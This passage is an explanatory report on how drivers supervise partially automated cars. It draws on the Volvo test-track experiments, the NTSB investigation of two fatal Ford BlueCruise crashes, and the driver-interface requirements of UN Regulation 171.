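|---|---|---|---|
| The car can drive the whole route, but supervise it | None | 30 | The car braked by itself |
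| A two-page manual on the limits and the driver's role | Look at the road | 16 | 5 crashed |
| A 30-minute class on the limits, with videos | Look at the road | 30 | 7 crashed |
| The same class | Look at the road and hold the wheel | 30 | 9 crashed |

The class explicitly taught that the system did not detect objects on the road, and it covered a scenario in which the driver had to brake or steer around one. Most people attended between a day and two weeks before their drive. In all groups except the first, the car neither braked for the obstacle nor gave a warning.

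The attention reminders appeared on the instrument panel when drivers looked away for too long, and became more insistent if they were ignored. A single glance of 3.4 seconds was enough to trigger one. Of the 30 drivers without reminders, 11 looked away or closed their eyes for more than eight seconds at a stretch, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. None of the 16 drivers with the manual and reminders looked away for that long.

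The results show that instructions and reminders are not enough to prevent these crashes. Instructions may still help, but the experiment could not isolate their effect because the only drivers without detailed instructions were in a car that braked by itself. The groups were also small. An experiment would need about 130 drivers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the crash rate from 28% to 14%.

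Victor and colleagues also had no group driving manually, so their experiments can't show how many of these drivers would have hit the obstacle without automation. A simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, compared driving with and without automation. Drivers responded to hazards later with the automation on and had less time left before a collision.

### How attentive the drivers were

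According to Victor and colleagues, the 21 drivers were looking at the obstacle when they crashed. Similarly, the five who crashed after reading the manual all looked ahead throughout the last five seconds. A driver monitoring system that checked only their eyes would not have detected a problem.

It fits less well for the 16 drivers who crashed after taking the class. About six of them looked away at least once in the last five seconds, compared with about three of the 44 who avoided the obstacle. Those who looked away and crashed may still have seen the obstacle before hitting it, but they had less time to respond. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) cites a further analysis in which 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road during the preceding half-hour. Inattention therefore seems to have contributed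 to some of the crashes.

Some drivers also failed to notice the obstacle while watching the road. Four of the five who crashed after reading the manual, and six of the 16 who crashed after the class, said they had not seen it before the car in front moved aside. The recordings show that their eyes were on the road when it first came into view.

Holding the wheel did not measurably help. Seven of the nine drivers in the hands-on group who crashed had their hands on the wheel beforehand.

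### Not knowing, not recognising, or waiting for the car

A driver who saw the obstacle and did nothing may not have known the limit. One driver who crashed after reading the manual said they had almost steered but thought the car would do it, and that someone who knew the car does not avoid such things would take the wheel. The class taught this limit, but the crash rate barely changed. Among drivers who faced the bag with only the reminders to look at the road, 5 of 16 crashed after reading the manual and 4 of 15 crashed after the class.

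However, drivers may not remember a class they attended, and they tend to forget limits they never encounter. The questionnaire before the drive collected background information, so it can't show who still knew the limit that day.

Another possibility is that drivers remembered the rule but did not realise it applied to the obstacle. "Objects on the road" may suggest a pothole or a fallen load rather than a car. One driver said they had trusted the system to cope because the obstacle was directly ahead and the XC90 had been braking for the car in front all along.

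After the class, 8 of 30 drivers hit each obstacle, the inflatable car and the bag. If failure to recognise the limit were the main cause, more drivers should have hit the car, because the bag is a more obvious example of an object on the road. But the equal numbers don't rule out that cause, because Pipkorn and colleagues found that drivers showed surprise earlier when the obstacle was the larger inflatable car. An earlier reaction could have offset a greater tendency to misjudge the car.

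The evidence is strongest for the remaining explanation, that drivers expected the car to act and waited too long. Of the 16 who crashed after the class, 11 said they realised too late that they needed to intervene. One recalled thinking at first that "it might handle this". Pipkorn and colleagues timed all 76 drivers' responses from video and vehicle data. Those who crashed generally reacted later at every stage, from the first sign of surprise to steering and braking, and some never touched the wheel.

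With only three seconds to act, a driver who waits for the car to brake can run out of room to stop. In the group whose car braked by itself, the car began braking two seconds before impact. A driver in another group who waited until about that point would have two seconds left. After one second to react, the car would be 19 m from the obstacle. Even hard braking at 8 m/s² takes about 24 m to stop a car from 70 km/h, so the driver could then avoid a crash only by steering.

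Expecting the car to act did not by itself lead to a crash. Pipkorn and colleagues cite interviews in which 95% of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to intervene, but 74% of those who avoided the obstacle had also expected it to or had been unsure. The drivers who avoided the obstacle stopped waiting for the car sooner.

Drivers gave these reasons after the event, and "I trusted the car" is an easy way to explain doing nothing and to put some of the blame on the car. The trust ratings have the same weakness. They averaged 6.2 out of 7 among drivers who crashed and 3.8 among those who did not. The setting may also have encouraged drivers to wait. Some said that hitting the target in a controlled test would probably not have been dangerous, and two of the five who crashed after reading the manual said they had chosen not to intervene.

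The data can therefore show that many drivers looked at the obstacle and responded late, but not whether they had forgotten the limit, failed to apply it or knowingly waited. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could test drivers' knowledge of the limit just before the drive and ask what the car would do in a set of pictured scenes, one of which shows a bag in the lane. A driver who fails the knowledge test does not know the limit. One who passes but predicts that the car will avoid the bag has not recognised that the limit applies to the bag. One who answers both correctly and still crashes must have failed at a later step, such as noticing the bag or deciding when to act. The questions might make drivers more alert, so the experimenter would need to hide the bag scene among many others and include a group that skips the questions.

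### Where better knowledge did help

Other research found that drivers who knew more about a system handled its failures better. Gaspar, Carney and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Driver's Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies*, formed the well-informed and poorly informed groups that Carney's team later compared with new owners. They asked 231 people four questions about ACC, then recruited from those who answered at least three correctly and those who answered at most one correctly. They widened the gap by teaching the first group about the system's limits and the second little more than how to use the controls. After a practice drive, the "strong" group answered 92% of questions about the limits correctly and the "weak" group 47%.

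The 78 drivers then met several difficult situations in a simulator. ACC failed to respond in three of them: the motorcycle, roadworks and drifting vehicle that the new owners later faced. Among drivers who switched ACC off, those in the strong group kept a greater minimum distance from the hazard (p = 0.04). They also switched it off sooner, though that difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Five drivers in the weak group and two in the strong group hit the motorcycle, and another strong-group driver hit the drifting vehicle.

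Drivers who scored higher on the whole questionnaire tended to switch ACC off faster, with correlations of −0.31 to −0.36 between score and response time in the three situations. Knowledge therefore accounted for about 10 to 13% of the variation in response time, a useful effect that still leaves most of the variation unexplained.

| | Victor and colleagues, after the class | Gaspar and colleagues |
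|---|---|---|
| What the system controlled | Steering, speed and gap | Speed and gap |
| Time since instruction | Mostly one day to two weeks | Same visit |
| Experience before the hazard | 30 minutes of nearly perfect driving | Several difficult situations in about 40 minutes |
| Comparison | All drivers had the same class | Strong and weak knowledge |
| Collisions | 16 of 60 drivers | 3 in the strong group, 5 in the weak group |

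The findings are compatible. Gaspar and colleagues found that people who knew the limits did better than people who did not, while Victor and colleagues found that many drivers failed even though all had received instruction. Differences in the task may also matter. Gaspar's drivers were steering throughout, had just learned the rules, and saw ACC have trouble more than once during the drive. Victor's drivers had little to do and had watched the car perform almost perfectly.

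The groups in the simulator differed in their prior experience with ACC as well as their training. Eighteen of the 39 strong-group drivers had driven a car with ACC, compared with three of the 39 in the weak group. Gaspar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate what people already knew from what they learned in the laboratory.

Gaspar and colleagues see the Volvo crashes as further evidence of weak mental models. Whether they are right depends partly on what "mental model" means. If it means what a driver predicts the car will do when action is needed, anyone who wrongly waits for the car to act has a poor one. If it means what a questionnaire measures, a driver could answer every question correctly and still crash.

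Boelhouwer, van den Beukel and colleagues (2019) ask in *Should I take over?* whether system knowledge helps drivers of partially automated cars decide when to take over. They are concerned both with drivers who rely on the system too much and with those who don't rely on it at all. The final obstacle in the Volvo experiments could reveal only overreliance, because every driver who faced it either needed to act or, in the first group, could do so harmlessly. A nervous driver who often took over without need would still have counted as a success.

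One situation in Gaspar's simulator drive gives limited evidence about the second mistake. The driver had been following another car with ACC set to 70 mph (113 km/h), and ACC then did respond to a vehicle travelling at 30 mph (48 km/h). Nine strong-group drivers left ACC on, compared with 16 in the weak group. Switching it off may have been sensible, since the car was closing fast and drivers could not be sure it would slow enough. But the difference may mean that learning about limits makes drivers more cautious in general, as well as better at judging when caution is necessary.

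### Practice in taking control

Drivers who have decided to act still need to find the hazard and steer around it. *Keeping the driver in the loop in conditionally automated driving* (Dillmann, den Hartigh and colleagues, 2021) tested whether it would help to keep drivers' eyes near the road and keep them in practice at steering. In a moving simulator, 88 BMW employees drove a Level 3 car while watching for numbers in a stream of symbols.

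The symbols appeared on the windscreen in half the conditions and on a tablet near the gear lever in the other half. For each location, one group let the car drive continuously, while the other had to take over four times and drive manually for at least 30 seconds each time. After about 13 minutes, all the drivers received a takeover request 4.8 seconds before reaching two crashed vehicles.

Drivers switched the automation off faster and steered more steadily when the task was on the windscreen, and also when they had practice. Only the group with both the windscreen task and practice did significantly better than the group that had the tablet and no practice during the drive. Its median response was 0.55 seconds faster, in which time a car at 130 km/h travels about 20 m, and its steering varied 37% less.

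Eight drivers crashed, about evenly across the four groups, so the experiment doesn't show that these gains prevent collisions. The researchers also excluded 52 of the 140 people they recruited, mostly because of simulator errors. Among drivers with the windscreen task, those who had to keep practising takeovers were less satisfied with the system.

Many of Victor's drivers failed to decide for themselves that they needed to act. Drivers in Dillmann and colleagues' experiment did not have to make that decision, because they all received a takeover request. Gaining half a second would help a driver on the Volvo track who had already decided to steer, but not one still waiting for the car to act. Regular practice might also teach drivers that they will sometimes have to take over, though the experiment did not measure their expectations.

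Practice can teach drivers the wrong lesson if the car corrects itself when they do nothing. Fifteen minutes before the 16 drivers with the manual reached the rubbish bag, their car slowly drifted into the next lane. Six did not intervene, and the car eventually steered back by itself. Victor and colleagues suggest that experience of one kind of failure may not carry over to another, or that drivers may regain trust within 15 minutes. The drift may also have taught some drivers that the car would steer back if they waited.

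### Tying a general rule to the event ahead

Victor and colleagues propose two remedies for manufacturers, neither of which they tested. One is to design automation that does not rely on the driver, which amounts to building a different kind of system. The other is to make it unmistakable that the system only assists a driver who leads and shares control at all times. However, some drivers still did not understand this after a class that told them they were responsible.

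Shared control is the more practical part of the proposal. It requires drivers to do some of the steering, whereas the hands-on group could hold the wheel while the car did all of it. In the experiment where the car steered towards a motorcycle, drivers did better with shared than with traded control. This supports shared control, but those drivers knew they would need to intervene and had not first spent half an hour with a nearly perfect system.

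Experiencing failures could make the rule more concrete. In the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Change in Mental Models of ADAS*, drivers understood ACC better as they gained experience over four simulator sessions. But Victor's results are a reason to measure what drivers do when they meet a new failure, as well as what they know.

An interface could also remind drivers of the rule at the moment it applies. A car that can't detect a rubbish bag can often detect that the vehicle ahead has left the lane. It could then play a short tone that drivers have learned to associate with checking the newly exposed road. The class would have explained why they need to check ("the car may not brake for what you find there"), so the tone would only have to signal when. A spoken explanation would take too much of the three seconds.

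The car can give this cue without recognising the obstacle. But vehicles change lanes all the time, and there is rarely anything dangerous in front of them, so drivers might come to ignore the tone, as they would any warning that is usually wrong.

The Volvo track would be a good place to test the idea. All the drivers could attend the same class and encounter the same bag, with the tone switched on for half of them. The drive would need to include many harmless lane changes before the bag appeared, because drivers who first heard the tone just before the bag would pay more attention to it than they would on an ordinary road.

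## Ford BlueCruise

In two crashes in February and March 2024, drivers using Ford's BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph (113 km/h), and three people died. Neither the drivers nor their cars braked or steered to avoid the crashes.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates serious transport accidents and recommends changes but cannot order them. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) uses data recorded by the cars to reconstruct where each driver was looking, which alerts they received and, for one car, what the software detected.

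### Two modes with different speed limits

Both cars were 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-Es with the first version of BlueCruise, which combines ACC with lane centring. It has two modes, each with its own icon on the instrument panel.

| | Hands-free | Hands-required |
|---|---|---|
| Where it works | Mapped motorways that Ford calls Blue Zones | Most roads with clear lane markings |
| Top cruising speed | 80 mph (129 km/h) | 113 mph (182 km/h) |
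| What the car monitors | The driver's gaze | The driver's gaze and force on the steering wheel |

If a driver in hands-free mode presses the accelerator and goes above 80 mph, the car automatically switches to hands-required mode. A driver who misses the new icon may not realise that they now have to keep their hands on the wheel. In hands-required mode, the car shows a visual alert after 15 seconds without any force on the wheel.

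In both modes, a camera on the steering column tracks the driver's eyes and head. If the driver looks away from the road for five continuous seconds, a message appears on the instrument panel. A chime sounds three seconds later if the driver is looking at the panel, or at the same time as the message if they are looking anywhere else, such as at the centre screen. If the driver still doesn't look up, the car gives a continuous sound and an alert the driver can feel, and eventually brakes, either to about 6 mph or to a stop.

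These attention alerts are action cues. They tell the driver to look at the road but not what to look for. Unlike a takeover request, they respond to the driver's eyes and don't depend on the car detecting a hazard, so they can help even in a silent failure. Their weakness in BlueCruise was that a single 0.2-second look at the road was enough to restart the five-second timer.

### What Ford learned before the launch

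The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* describes confidential documents from BlueCruise's development, which Ford submitted to NHTSA when the agency investigated the system. In June 2018, Ford asked more than 40 people to drive a Cadillac with GM's Super Cruise near Grand Rapids, Michigan. One in four wrongly believed that if automatic steering failed and the car left its lane, Super Cruise would steer it back, when the driver has to do this. 80% missed the first warning to take the wheel, a flashing green light, but noticed later warnings.

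In 2019, Ford tested its own prototype on Highway 101 in California. 60% of drivers wrongly believed that the car would return to its lane by itself, and more than half failed to press the correct button for adaptive cruise control. When Ford staged a situation in which drivers had to take over, 10% did not respond to the first prompts. Ford said in its presentation on the study that it was "still not clear to the driver" that steering back into the lane was the driver's job.

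In both studies, some people who had just driven the car made the same mistake about responsibility. This is more worrying than missing the green light, because a driver who misses the first warning may notice the next one, but a driver who expects the car to correct its own steering may wait for a correction it will not make. The studies do not show that Ford's prototype was more confusing than GM's system, because the drivers and roads were different and one in four of the 2018 group is only about ten people.

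GM told The Wall Street Journal that the 2018 study doesn't reflect its current system or how familiar customers now are with hands-free driving. Ford replied that it had refined the dashboard graphics and the wording of alerts before it launched BlueCruise in 2021. It also said that nearly all participants in its pre-launch tests understood the "critical components" of the features after one drive, and that it has found no sign of confusion among customers since.

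Ford's claim about a single drive is plausible for anything that comes up on every trip, such as which button to press or when to hold the wheel. It is less reassuring about limits that drivers rarely encounter. A test drive is unlikely to include a broken-down car in a motorway lane, and it is unclear from the claim whether the "critical components" included how the system responds to one. Singer and Jenness found that one smooth drive can even make people more confident about situations they have not met.

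Customer reports are hard to interpret too. NHTSA has received more than 2,000 reports of problems with BlueCruise or Ford's other automated features. According to Ford, about three dozen involved crashes, and nine of those involved hands-free driving. In another crash, near Toledo, Ohio, a Ford pickup hit a guardrail and rolled over. The driver's wife, a Ford engineer who was with him, told the company that he had tried to switch BlueCruise off but it would not disengage. Ford said the vehicle's data showed that the automation had been off for at least 20 seconds and that he had pressed the accelerator fully. As in the Katy crash, the data do not show whether the driver was confused about the mode.

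### A limit that the manual left out

Ford designed the car's cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles when the car is traveling above 65 mph (105 km/h), even if the sensors have detected them. A vehicle counts as stationary if the sensors have never registered it as moving. Ford told the NTSB that it made this choice because the sensors can mistake signs, overpasses and bridge supports for stopped vehicles, and sudden, unnecessary braking endangers the traffic behind. Below 65 mph, the cruise control can slow down for a stationary vehicle, but only if the system is sure that the object is a hazard.

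A driver would find this rule almost impossible to work out from experience, because the stopped vehicles it applies to look the same as those it doesn't. Suppose the car is travelling at 70 mph and the traffic ahead brakes to a halt. The sensors have registered those vehicles as moving, so the rule does not stop cruise control from slowing for them. If the car later approaches a broken-down vehicle that was already stationary when it came into range, the rule does apply.

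The owner's manual included a general warning that cruise control is not a system for avoiding crashes, but it didn't mention the 65 mph rule. According to the manual, automatic emergency braking, a separate system meant to brake hard when a collision is close, could detect both moving and stationary vehicles up to the car's maximum speed, though it was less able to detect vehicles without tail lights at night. Yet Ford told NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this type to brake for a stationary vehicle in conditions like those of the two crashes. A driver who had studied the manual could reasonably have concluded that emergency braking would handle anything cruise control missed.

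The display does not seem to have shown drivers the 65 mph limit. NTSB describes the mode icons and attention alerts in detail but mentions no display of the limit, though it never states that there was none. The only speed-related mode change it describes happens at 80 mph. Between 65 and 80 mph, drivers could therefore see an icon indicating that they could take their hands off the wheel, even though cruise control would not slow for a broken-down car.

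Ford could easily display this limit, because the car already measures its speed. Above 65 mph, the words "Will not slow for stopped vehicles" could appear beside the mode icon. On American motorways the message would be showing for most of the trip, so drivers would soon stop noticing it. It might still help in the first few weeks, when drivers are forming their ideas about the car.

The rule may not have affected either crash. In San Antonio, the module that should have stored what the car detected recorded nothing, so nobody knows whether the car detected the vehicle ahead. In Philadelphia, the car first recorded the stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, too late for slowing to make much difference. Both drivers needed to know the broader fact that, at motorway speed, none of the car's systems could be relied on to stop for a stationary vehicle.

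### San Antonio

At 9:48 pm on 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving home to Houston on Interstate 10, following directions on the centre screen to a charging station. His car was in hands-free mode in the middle lane, travelling at 74.7 mph (120 km/h) in a 70 mph zone, when it hit a Honda CR-V stopped in the same lane. The Honda's driver, who died in the crash, had a blood alcohol level about four times the legal limit, which may be why the Honda was stopped there.

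An attentive driver would have had a good chance of avoiding the Honda. The road was straight and lit, with a clear view of the Honda for about 400 m, or 12 seconds at that speed. At least some of the Honda's lights were probably on. Another driver had reached it seconds earlier and changed lanes in time.

The Ford's driver received two attention alerts, 29 and 8 seconds before impact, each after he had looked away for at least five seconds. The car recorded his every glance in the last five seconds before impact. The distances in the table are based on a speed of 74.7 mph, at which a car covers 33.4 m each second, or 167 m in five seconds.

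| Where the driver looked | For how long | Distance to the Honda when the glance began |
|---|---|---|
| Centre screen | 1.4 s | 167 m |
| Road | 0.4 s | 120 m |
| Centre screen | 1.6 s | 107 m |
| Road | 0.4 s | 53 m |
| Centre screen | 1.0 s | 40 m |
| Road | 0.2 s | 7 m |

The driver looked at the road for one second out of five. (NTSB puts the total at 0.4 seconds in one passage, but the glances it lists add up to one second.) If he took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked hard, at 8 m/s², he would have needed about 120 m to stop. The Honda was that far away when he first glanced at the road, so he would have had to recognise it instantly to stop in time. After that, he could only have steered around it or slowed down before hitting it.

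Throughout these five seconds, the monitoring software rated the driver as attentive, with medium to high confidence. Each look at the road restarted the timer, so no alert came. The pattern was deadly even though none of his glances at the screen exceeded two seconds, the maximum in NHTSA's design guidelines for in-car devices.

Laboratory studies that NTSB cites suggest that how much a driver can take in during a 0.4-second glance depends on what the driver expects. When half of the road scenes contained a hazard, people could detect sudden, obvious ones within about half a second. When only 1% of the scenes contained one, people missed 57% of the hazards. A stationary car on a nearly empty motorway at night is a rare hazard, and drivers who believe their own car would brake for it have even less reason to look for one.

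It is not known whether this driver believed that. The NTSB concluded that he understood BlueCruise and its limitations, because he had bought the car new, driven it nearly 12,000 miles and shown knowledge of the system when he talked to Ford. But he declined an interview with investigators, and he could not have learned the 65 mph rule from the manual. He told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road. His recorded glances are good evidence that he relied on the car too much, but they do not show what he expected it to do about a stopped vehicle.

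He seems to have obeyed the car's alerts. Earlier in the trip, BlueCruise twice switched from hands-free to hands-required mode and displayed an alert, and each time he applied force to the wheel within two seconds. Neither of the later attention alerts progressed to the stronger stages, so he presumably looked up each time. When the second one sounded, the Honda was about 267 m away, and he could have taken more than four seconds to recognise it and still had room to stop. But three seconds after the alert, he was looking at the screen again.

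### Philadelphia

At 3:16 am on 3 March 2024, a 23-year-old woman was driving through roadworks on Interstate 95 with her car in hands-free mode. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. Her car hit the Elantra at 72 mph (116 km/h). Both men died, one standing beside the cars and the other getting out.

The NTSB lists alcohol first in its account of the probable cause. It estimates that the driver's blood alcohol level was 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL when she crashed, around twice the legal limit of 0.08, and adds that cannabis may have worsened her impairment. Alcohol slows responses and impairs judgement, so this crash is weak evidence about how a sober driver would have used the same interface.

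She was also driving 27 mph over the temporary limit of 45 mph. A bend and a slight crest would have hidden the Elantra until she was about 160 m away. Under the same assumptions about reaction and braking as before, an alert driver at 71 mph would need 111 m to stop, leaving about 1.5 seconds to recognise that the Elantra was stationary. At 45 mph, the driver would need only 55 m to stop and have just over 5 seconds. The margin may have been smaller, because another car ahead of the Ford swerved around the Elantra shortly before the crash and may have blocked the view.

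Ford's warning and emergency braking systems had performed well in tests at up to about 50 mph, and NTSB concluded that at the lower speed of 45 mph they would have been more likely to alert the driver sooner or reduce the impact. At that speed, cruise control could also have slowed the car for a stationary vehicle it had detected.

Finally, she was probably using a phone. A photograph taken by the monitoring camera two seconds before impact shows her facing forward with her eyes open, holding a dark rectangular object near the top of the steering wheel. The software recorded her gaze as on the road for the last five seconds before the crash. Investigators tested this by putting another driver in the same position in a stationary Mach-E. When he looked at a phone held there, the software classified him as looking through the windscreen. The camera was too low to show anything between the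 top of the wheel and the road.

Investigators could only infer that she was using the phone, because she was not calling or texting at the time and they could not examine it. She had received one attention alert 26 seconds before the crash. The NTSB suspects that she held the phone where she did to avoid more alerts. If so, she used an accurate understanding of what the camera could detect to avoid them.

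### What a better interface could have changed

| Change | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Count repeated short glances away | Could have helped if the count went back far enough | No help, because the software recorded her eyes as on the road |
| Recognise a phone at the top of the wheel | Not relevant | Could have prompted an alert, but she might have responded slowly |
| Show that the car may not stop for stationary vehicles | Might have discouraged long looks at the screen | Unlikely to help a driver this impaired |
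| Draw the vehicles the car has detected | Unknown, because the car stored no record | Would probably have shown no vehicle in the lane until the last half-second |
| Read directions aloud and simplify the map | Could have removed some of the reason to look down | Not relevant |

Stopping short looks at the road from restarting the timer would not have been enough on its own to prevent the San Antonio crash. If the timer had paused during each look and then resumed, counting from the start of the five-second record, it would have reached only 4 seconds by the time of the crash, so a five-second limit would not have triggered an alert. A three-second limit would have triggered an alert 1.6 seconds before impact, when the Honda was 53 m away and it was too late to stop.

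A warning would have come in time only if the system had also counted the driver's earlier long glances away from the road. The NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before impact, although the period was actually a few seconds longer because the first long glance began at least 34 seconds before impact. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, already rewards monitoring that adds up repeated glances. A car with such monitoring might have told the driver that he had been looking away for much of the past half-minute. It could also have suspended hands-free mode until he had watched the road for several seconds.

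Even with a better count, drivers can come to treat any attention alert as a timer that tells them when they next have to look up. In a study of everyday driving cited by the NTSB, drivers using a mode that required hands on the wheel received a first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average, or about once every three minutes at 65 mph. They had presumably learned that the warning was harmless if they responded to it. An alert can get drivers to look back at the road, but if they don't expect to see a hazard, they may look too briefly to notice one.

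That is the best argument for also showing drivers the limit. A driver who knows the car may drive straight into a stationary vehicle has a reason to keep watching after the alert stops. But more than a quarter of the drivers who took the Volvo class still crashed. A message about the limit might have changed how the San Antonio driver divided his attention, but there is no strong reason to think it would have saved him.

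A display of detected vehicles could have made things worse in the Philadelphia crash. From 1.6 to 0.6 seconds before impact, the car recorded no vehicle in the lane ahead. At 0.4 seconds before impact, it registered the Elantra 15 m away, with a confidence of 0 on a scale where emergency braking required 5. A screen based on the same data would have shown an empty lane while the Elantra was in plain view.

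### Restricting the system instead of relying on the driver

Ford let drivers set a cruising speed well above the speed limit, which left them to judge whether that was safe. To judge it properly, they would have to know how well emergency braking works in darkness, at high speed and with stationary vehicles ahead. NTSB wrote that expecting this of drivers "is not an effective safety strategy". The agency applies similar reasoning to inattention as it does to speeding, arguing that instructions and warnings have had limited effect and that a design that keeps the driver involved is a stronger approach.

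Its six new recommendations follow from that view:

- Ford should improve its driver monitoring so that it counts repeated short glances, can tell a look at the road from a look at a phone held in front of it, and times its alerts to keep drivers' eyes off the road as briefly as possible.
- Ford should allow BlueCruise to run only with emergency braking switched on, and should limit how far the car can exceed the speed limit.
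- NHTSA should require similar monitoring in all new cars capable of Level 2.
- NHTSA should require these cars to record what the automation was doing and which alerts it gave.
- NHTSA should require them to notify the manufacturer of serious crashes. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the investigators.
- The US Department of Transportation should issue guidelines for Level 2 systems, including maximum speeds based on what each system can handle.

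In its six recommendations, NTSB does not ask Ford to put the 65 mph rule in the manual or on the display. This is strange, since NTSB points out that the manual did not mention the rule. Adding it would cost Ford very little, and drivers can't account for a limit they haven't been told about. The omission makes more sense if the agency assumes that few drivers would read the sentence and fewer would remember it.

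BlueCruise already restricts hands-free mode to roads that Ford has mapped and approved, so drivers don't need to know which roads are suitable. This works equally well for someone who has never opened the manual, has rented the car for a day or has been drinking. A speed restriction could work the same way. The car had an optional version of cruise control that read speed limits from signs and maps, but BlueCruise did not require it, and the driver could set it to exceed the limit by up to 20 mph. At that setting, it would still have allowed 65 mph in the Philadelphia roadworks, where the limit was 45 mph. With no tolerance, it would have held the car to 45 mph, but only if the camera had read the temporary signs, because the map still gave the limit as 55 mph.

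Ford could also limit hands-free mode to 65 mph, because cruise control does not brake for stationary vehicles above that speed. NTSB does not propose this limit, and it would have drawbacks. A car held to 65 mph on a 70 mph road would obstruct faster traffic, and many drivers would switch to hands-required mode, in which the same cruise control runs at up to 113 mph. Even at lower speeds, the car might not detect what is ahead. Ford could instead let cruise control brake for stationary objects at any speed, but then it would also brake unnecessarily for bridges and signs more often.

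Restrictions also don't make drivers look at the road. At 65 mph, the San Antonio driver would have needed about 96 m to stop instead of 120 m, but his glances at the road would have been just as short. Better emergency braking would have helped more in his case. A federal standard due in September 2029 will require emergency braking on most new cars to avoid a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph and to activate at up to about 90 mph. NTSB calculates that a car that began emergency braking at 74 mph, 45 m from the Honda, would hit it at about 39 mph. Based on earlier crash data, the lower impact speed would reduce the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%.

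The case for restricting BlueCruise is strongest where the car can recognise a danger that the driver may be unable or unwilling to respond to, such as excessive speed in roadworks. It is weaker for stationary vehicles, because the car may not detect them. Until emergency braking improves, the driver has to watch for them.

### Ford's response

During the investigation, Ford maintained that BlueCruise is not a crash avoidance system. *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes* reports Ford's position that its systems "do not replace the driver's attention, judgment, and need to control the vehicle". This correctly describes the driver's responsibility at Level 2, but Ford's 2019 study had found that many drivers did not understand that responsibility.

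Ford also told The Wall Street Journal that its technology is safer than driving unassisted if drivers pay attention. NTSB cites a 2024 IIHS study, which found that Nissan and BMW cars with Level 2 systems did not crash less often than similar cars with only warnings and emergency braking. Those were older systems from other manufacturers, so the result may not apply to BlueCruise, but it is a reason to ask for crash rates that cover all drivers, whether or not they pay attention.

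NTSB (2026) sent its recommendations to Ford, NHTSA and the Department of Transportation on 14 April and asked for replies within 90 days, by 13 July. It is unclear whether Ford has replied or changed BlueCruise as a result. News coverage since April does not appear to mention a reply or a recall, but the agency's correspondence on recommendations is public, so a reply could be on file without having been reported.

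## What rules and safety ratings require of the interface

A government authority has to approve a new Level 2 system before a carmaker can sell it in the European Union. The authority audits the manufacturer's documents and tests the car on a track and on public roads. The main conditions for approval are in *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which came into force in September 2024. This regulation comes from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle rules also apply in some countries outside Europe, such as Japan. Some simpler systems still fall under an older steering regulation.

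### What the car must show

Regulation 171 requires a mixture of status information and action cues. The car must tell the driver:

- whether the system or function is active or on standby
- which manoeuvre it is making, and which it intends to make
- when it has reached a limit, or detects one ahead
- when it has a fault
- when the driver has to do something

The messages must also "actively encourage driver understanding of the state of the system", its capabilities and the driver's responsibilities. This clause comes closest to the aim of an accurate mental model. A car must always meet a requirement that begins "the system shall", but this one is worded "shall be designed to", which the regulation uses for requirements that are hard to verify from performance. The authority can check those by examining the design instead.

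Manufacturers must have strategies to ensure mode awareness, meaning that drivers know which driving mode is active, and to prevent overreliance on the automation. They demonstrate this by meeting the regulation's requirements for displays, monitoring and alerts, so a car can comply even if its drivers are often wrong about the mode.

When the system detects that it has passed a limit, it must go to standby and notify the driver immediately. When it detects a limit ahead, it must inform the driver "with appropriate lead time", but the rules don't give a number for this. If the manufacturer knows of a limit that the system can't detect, it must convince the authority that this doesn't make the system unsafe. Drivers have to learn about such a limit from the manual or other instructions.

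These rules would help somewhat on the resurfaced bend, where steering support stopped and an icon silently turned grey. The system would have to keep steering as far as it could instead of stopping suddenly. Once a front tyre began to cross the lane marking, the car would have to add a sound or vibration to the visual warning. Before that, the manufacturer can choose which senses the warning uses, so a grey icon might be enough to meet the rules.

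The regulation would probably also have required Ford to disclose that, above 65 mph, BlueCruise's cruise control does not slow for stationary vehicles. The regulation defines a system boundary as a measurable limit set by the manufacturer, and the information for users must cover these boundaries. It is less clear whether the car would have to display anything at 65 mph, since cruise control stays active and still responds to moving traffic.

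### How the alerts must escalate

The regulation is much more exact about the driver's attention than about the driver's understanding. The table shows how soon the car must respond when a driver looks away and doesn't look back. Manufacturers can make the car respond sooner or skip stages.

| Time since the driver looked away | Response | Distance covered at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | Request to look at the road | 167 m |
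| 8 s | Stronger request, with sound or vibration | 267 m |
| 13 s | Instruction to take control immediately | 433 m |
| 18 s | Start of an automatic safe stop | 600 m |

Warnings for taking hands off the wheel escalate more slowly. The car first asks the driver to hold the wheel after five seconds, or after up to ten if the driver is watching the road. It must add a sound or vibration within another ten seconds.

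Testers can verify all of these times on a track with a stopwatch, but the limits would not by themselves have prevented the San Antonio crash. The regulation lets a car treat the driver as attentive again after a look at the road of "at least 200 milliseconds", if that is long enough for the situation. In San Antonio, the driver's last three looks at the road all met this minimum. But manufacturers must also have a strategy for repeated short looks away, such as requiring a longer look at the road before the timer restarts. BlueCruise's timer alone would not have met this rule. The regulation doesn't specify how many short looks away are too many.

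UNECE's introduction to the regulation also states that monitoring systems cannot directly assess "cognitive disengagement". A driver can look straight ahead while thinking about something else, or while waiting for the car to brake, as many drivers did on the Volvo track.

One part of the regulation limits what the car can do, rather than requiring it to inform the driver. Drivers may not set the car to keep exceeding the speed limit by a chosen amount, which the optional cruise control on the Fords that crashed allowed.

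### What manufacturers must tell users

Manufacturers must provide free information in addition to the manual, such as a video or website, in language a non-technical reader can follow. It must explain the driver's responsibilities, the system's limits and modes, what its messages mean, and what the car does when it reaches or exceeds a limit.

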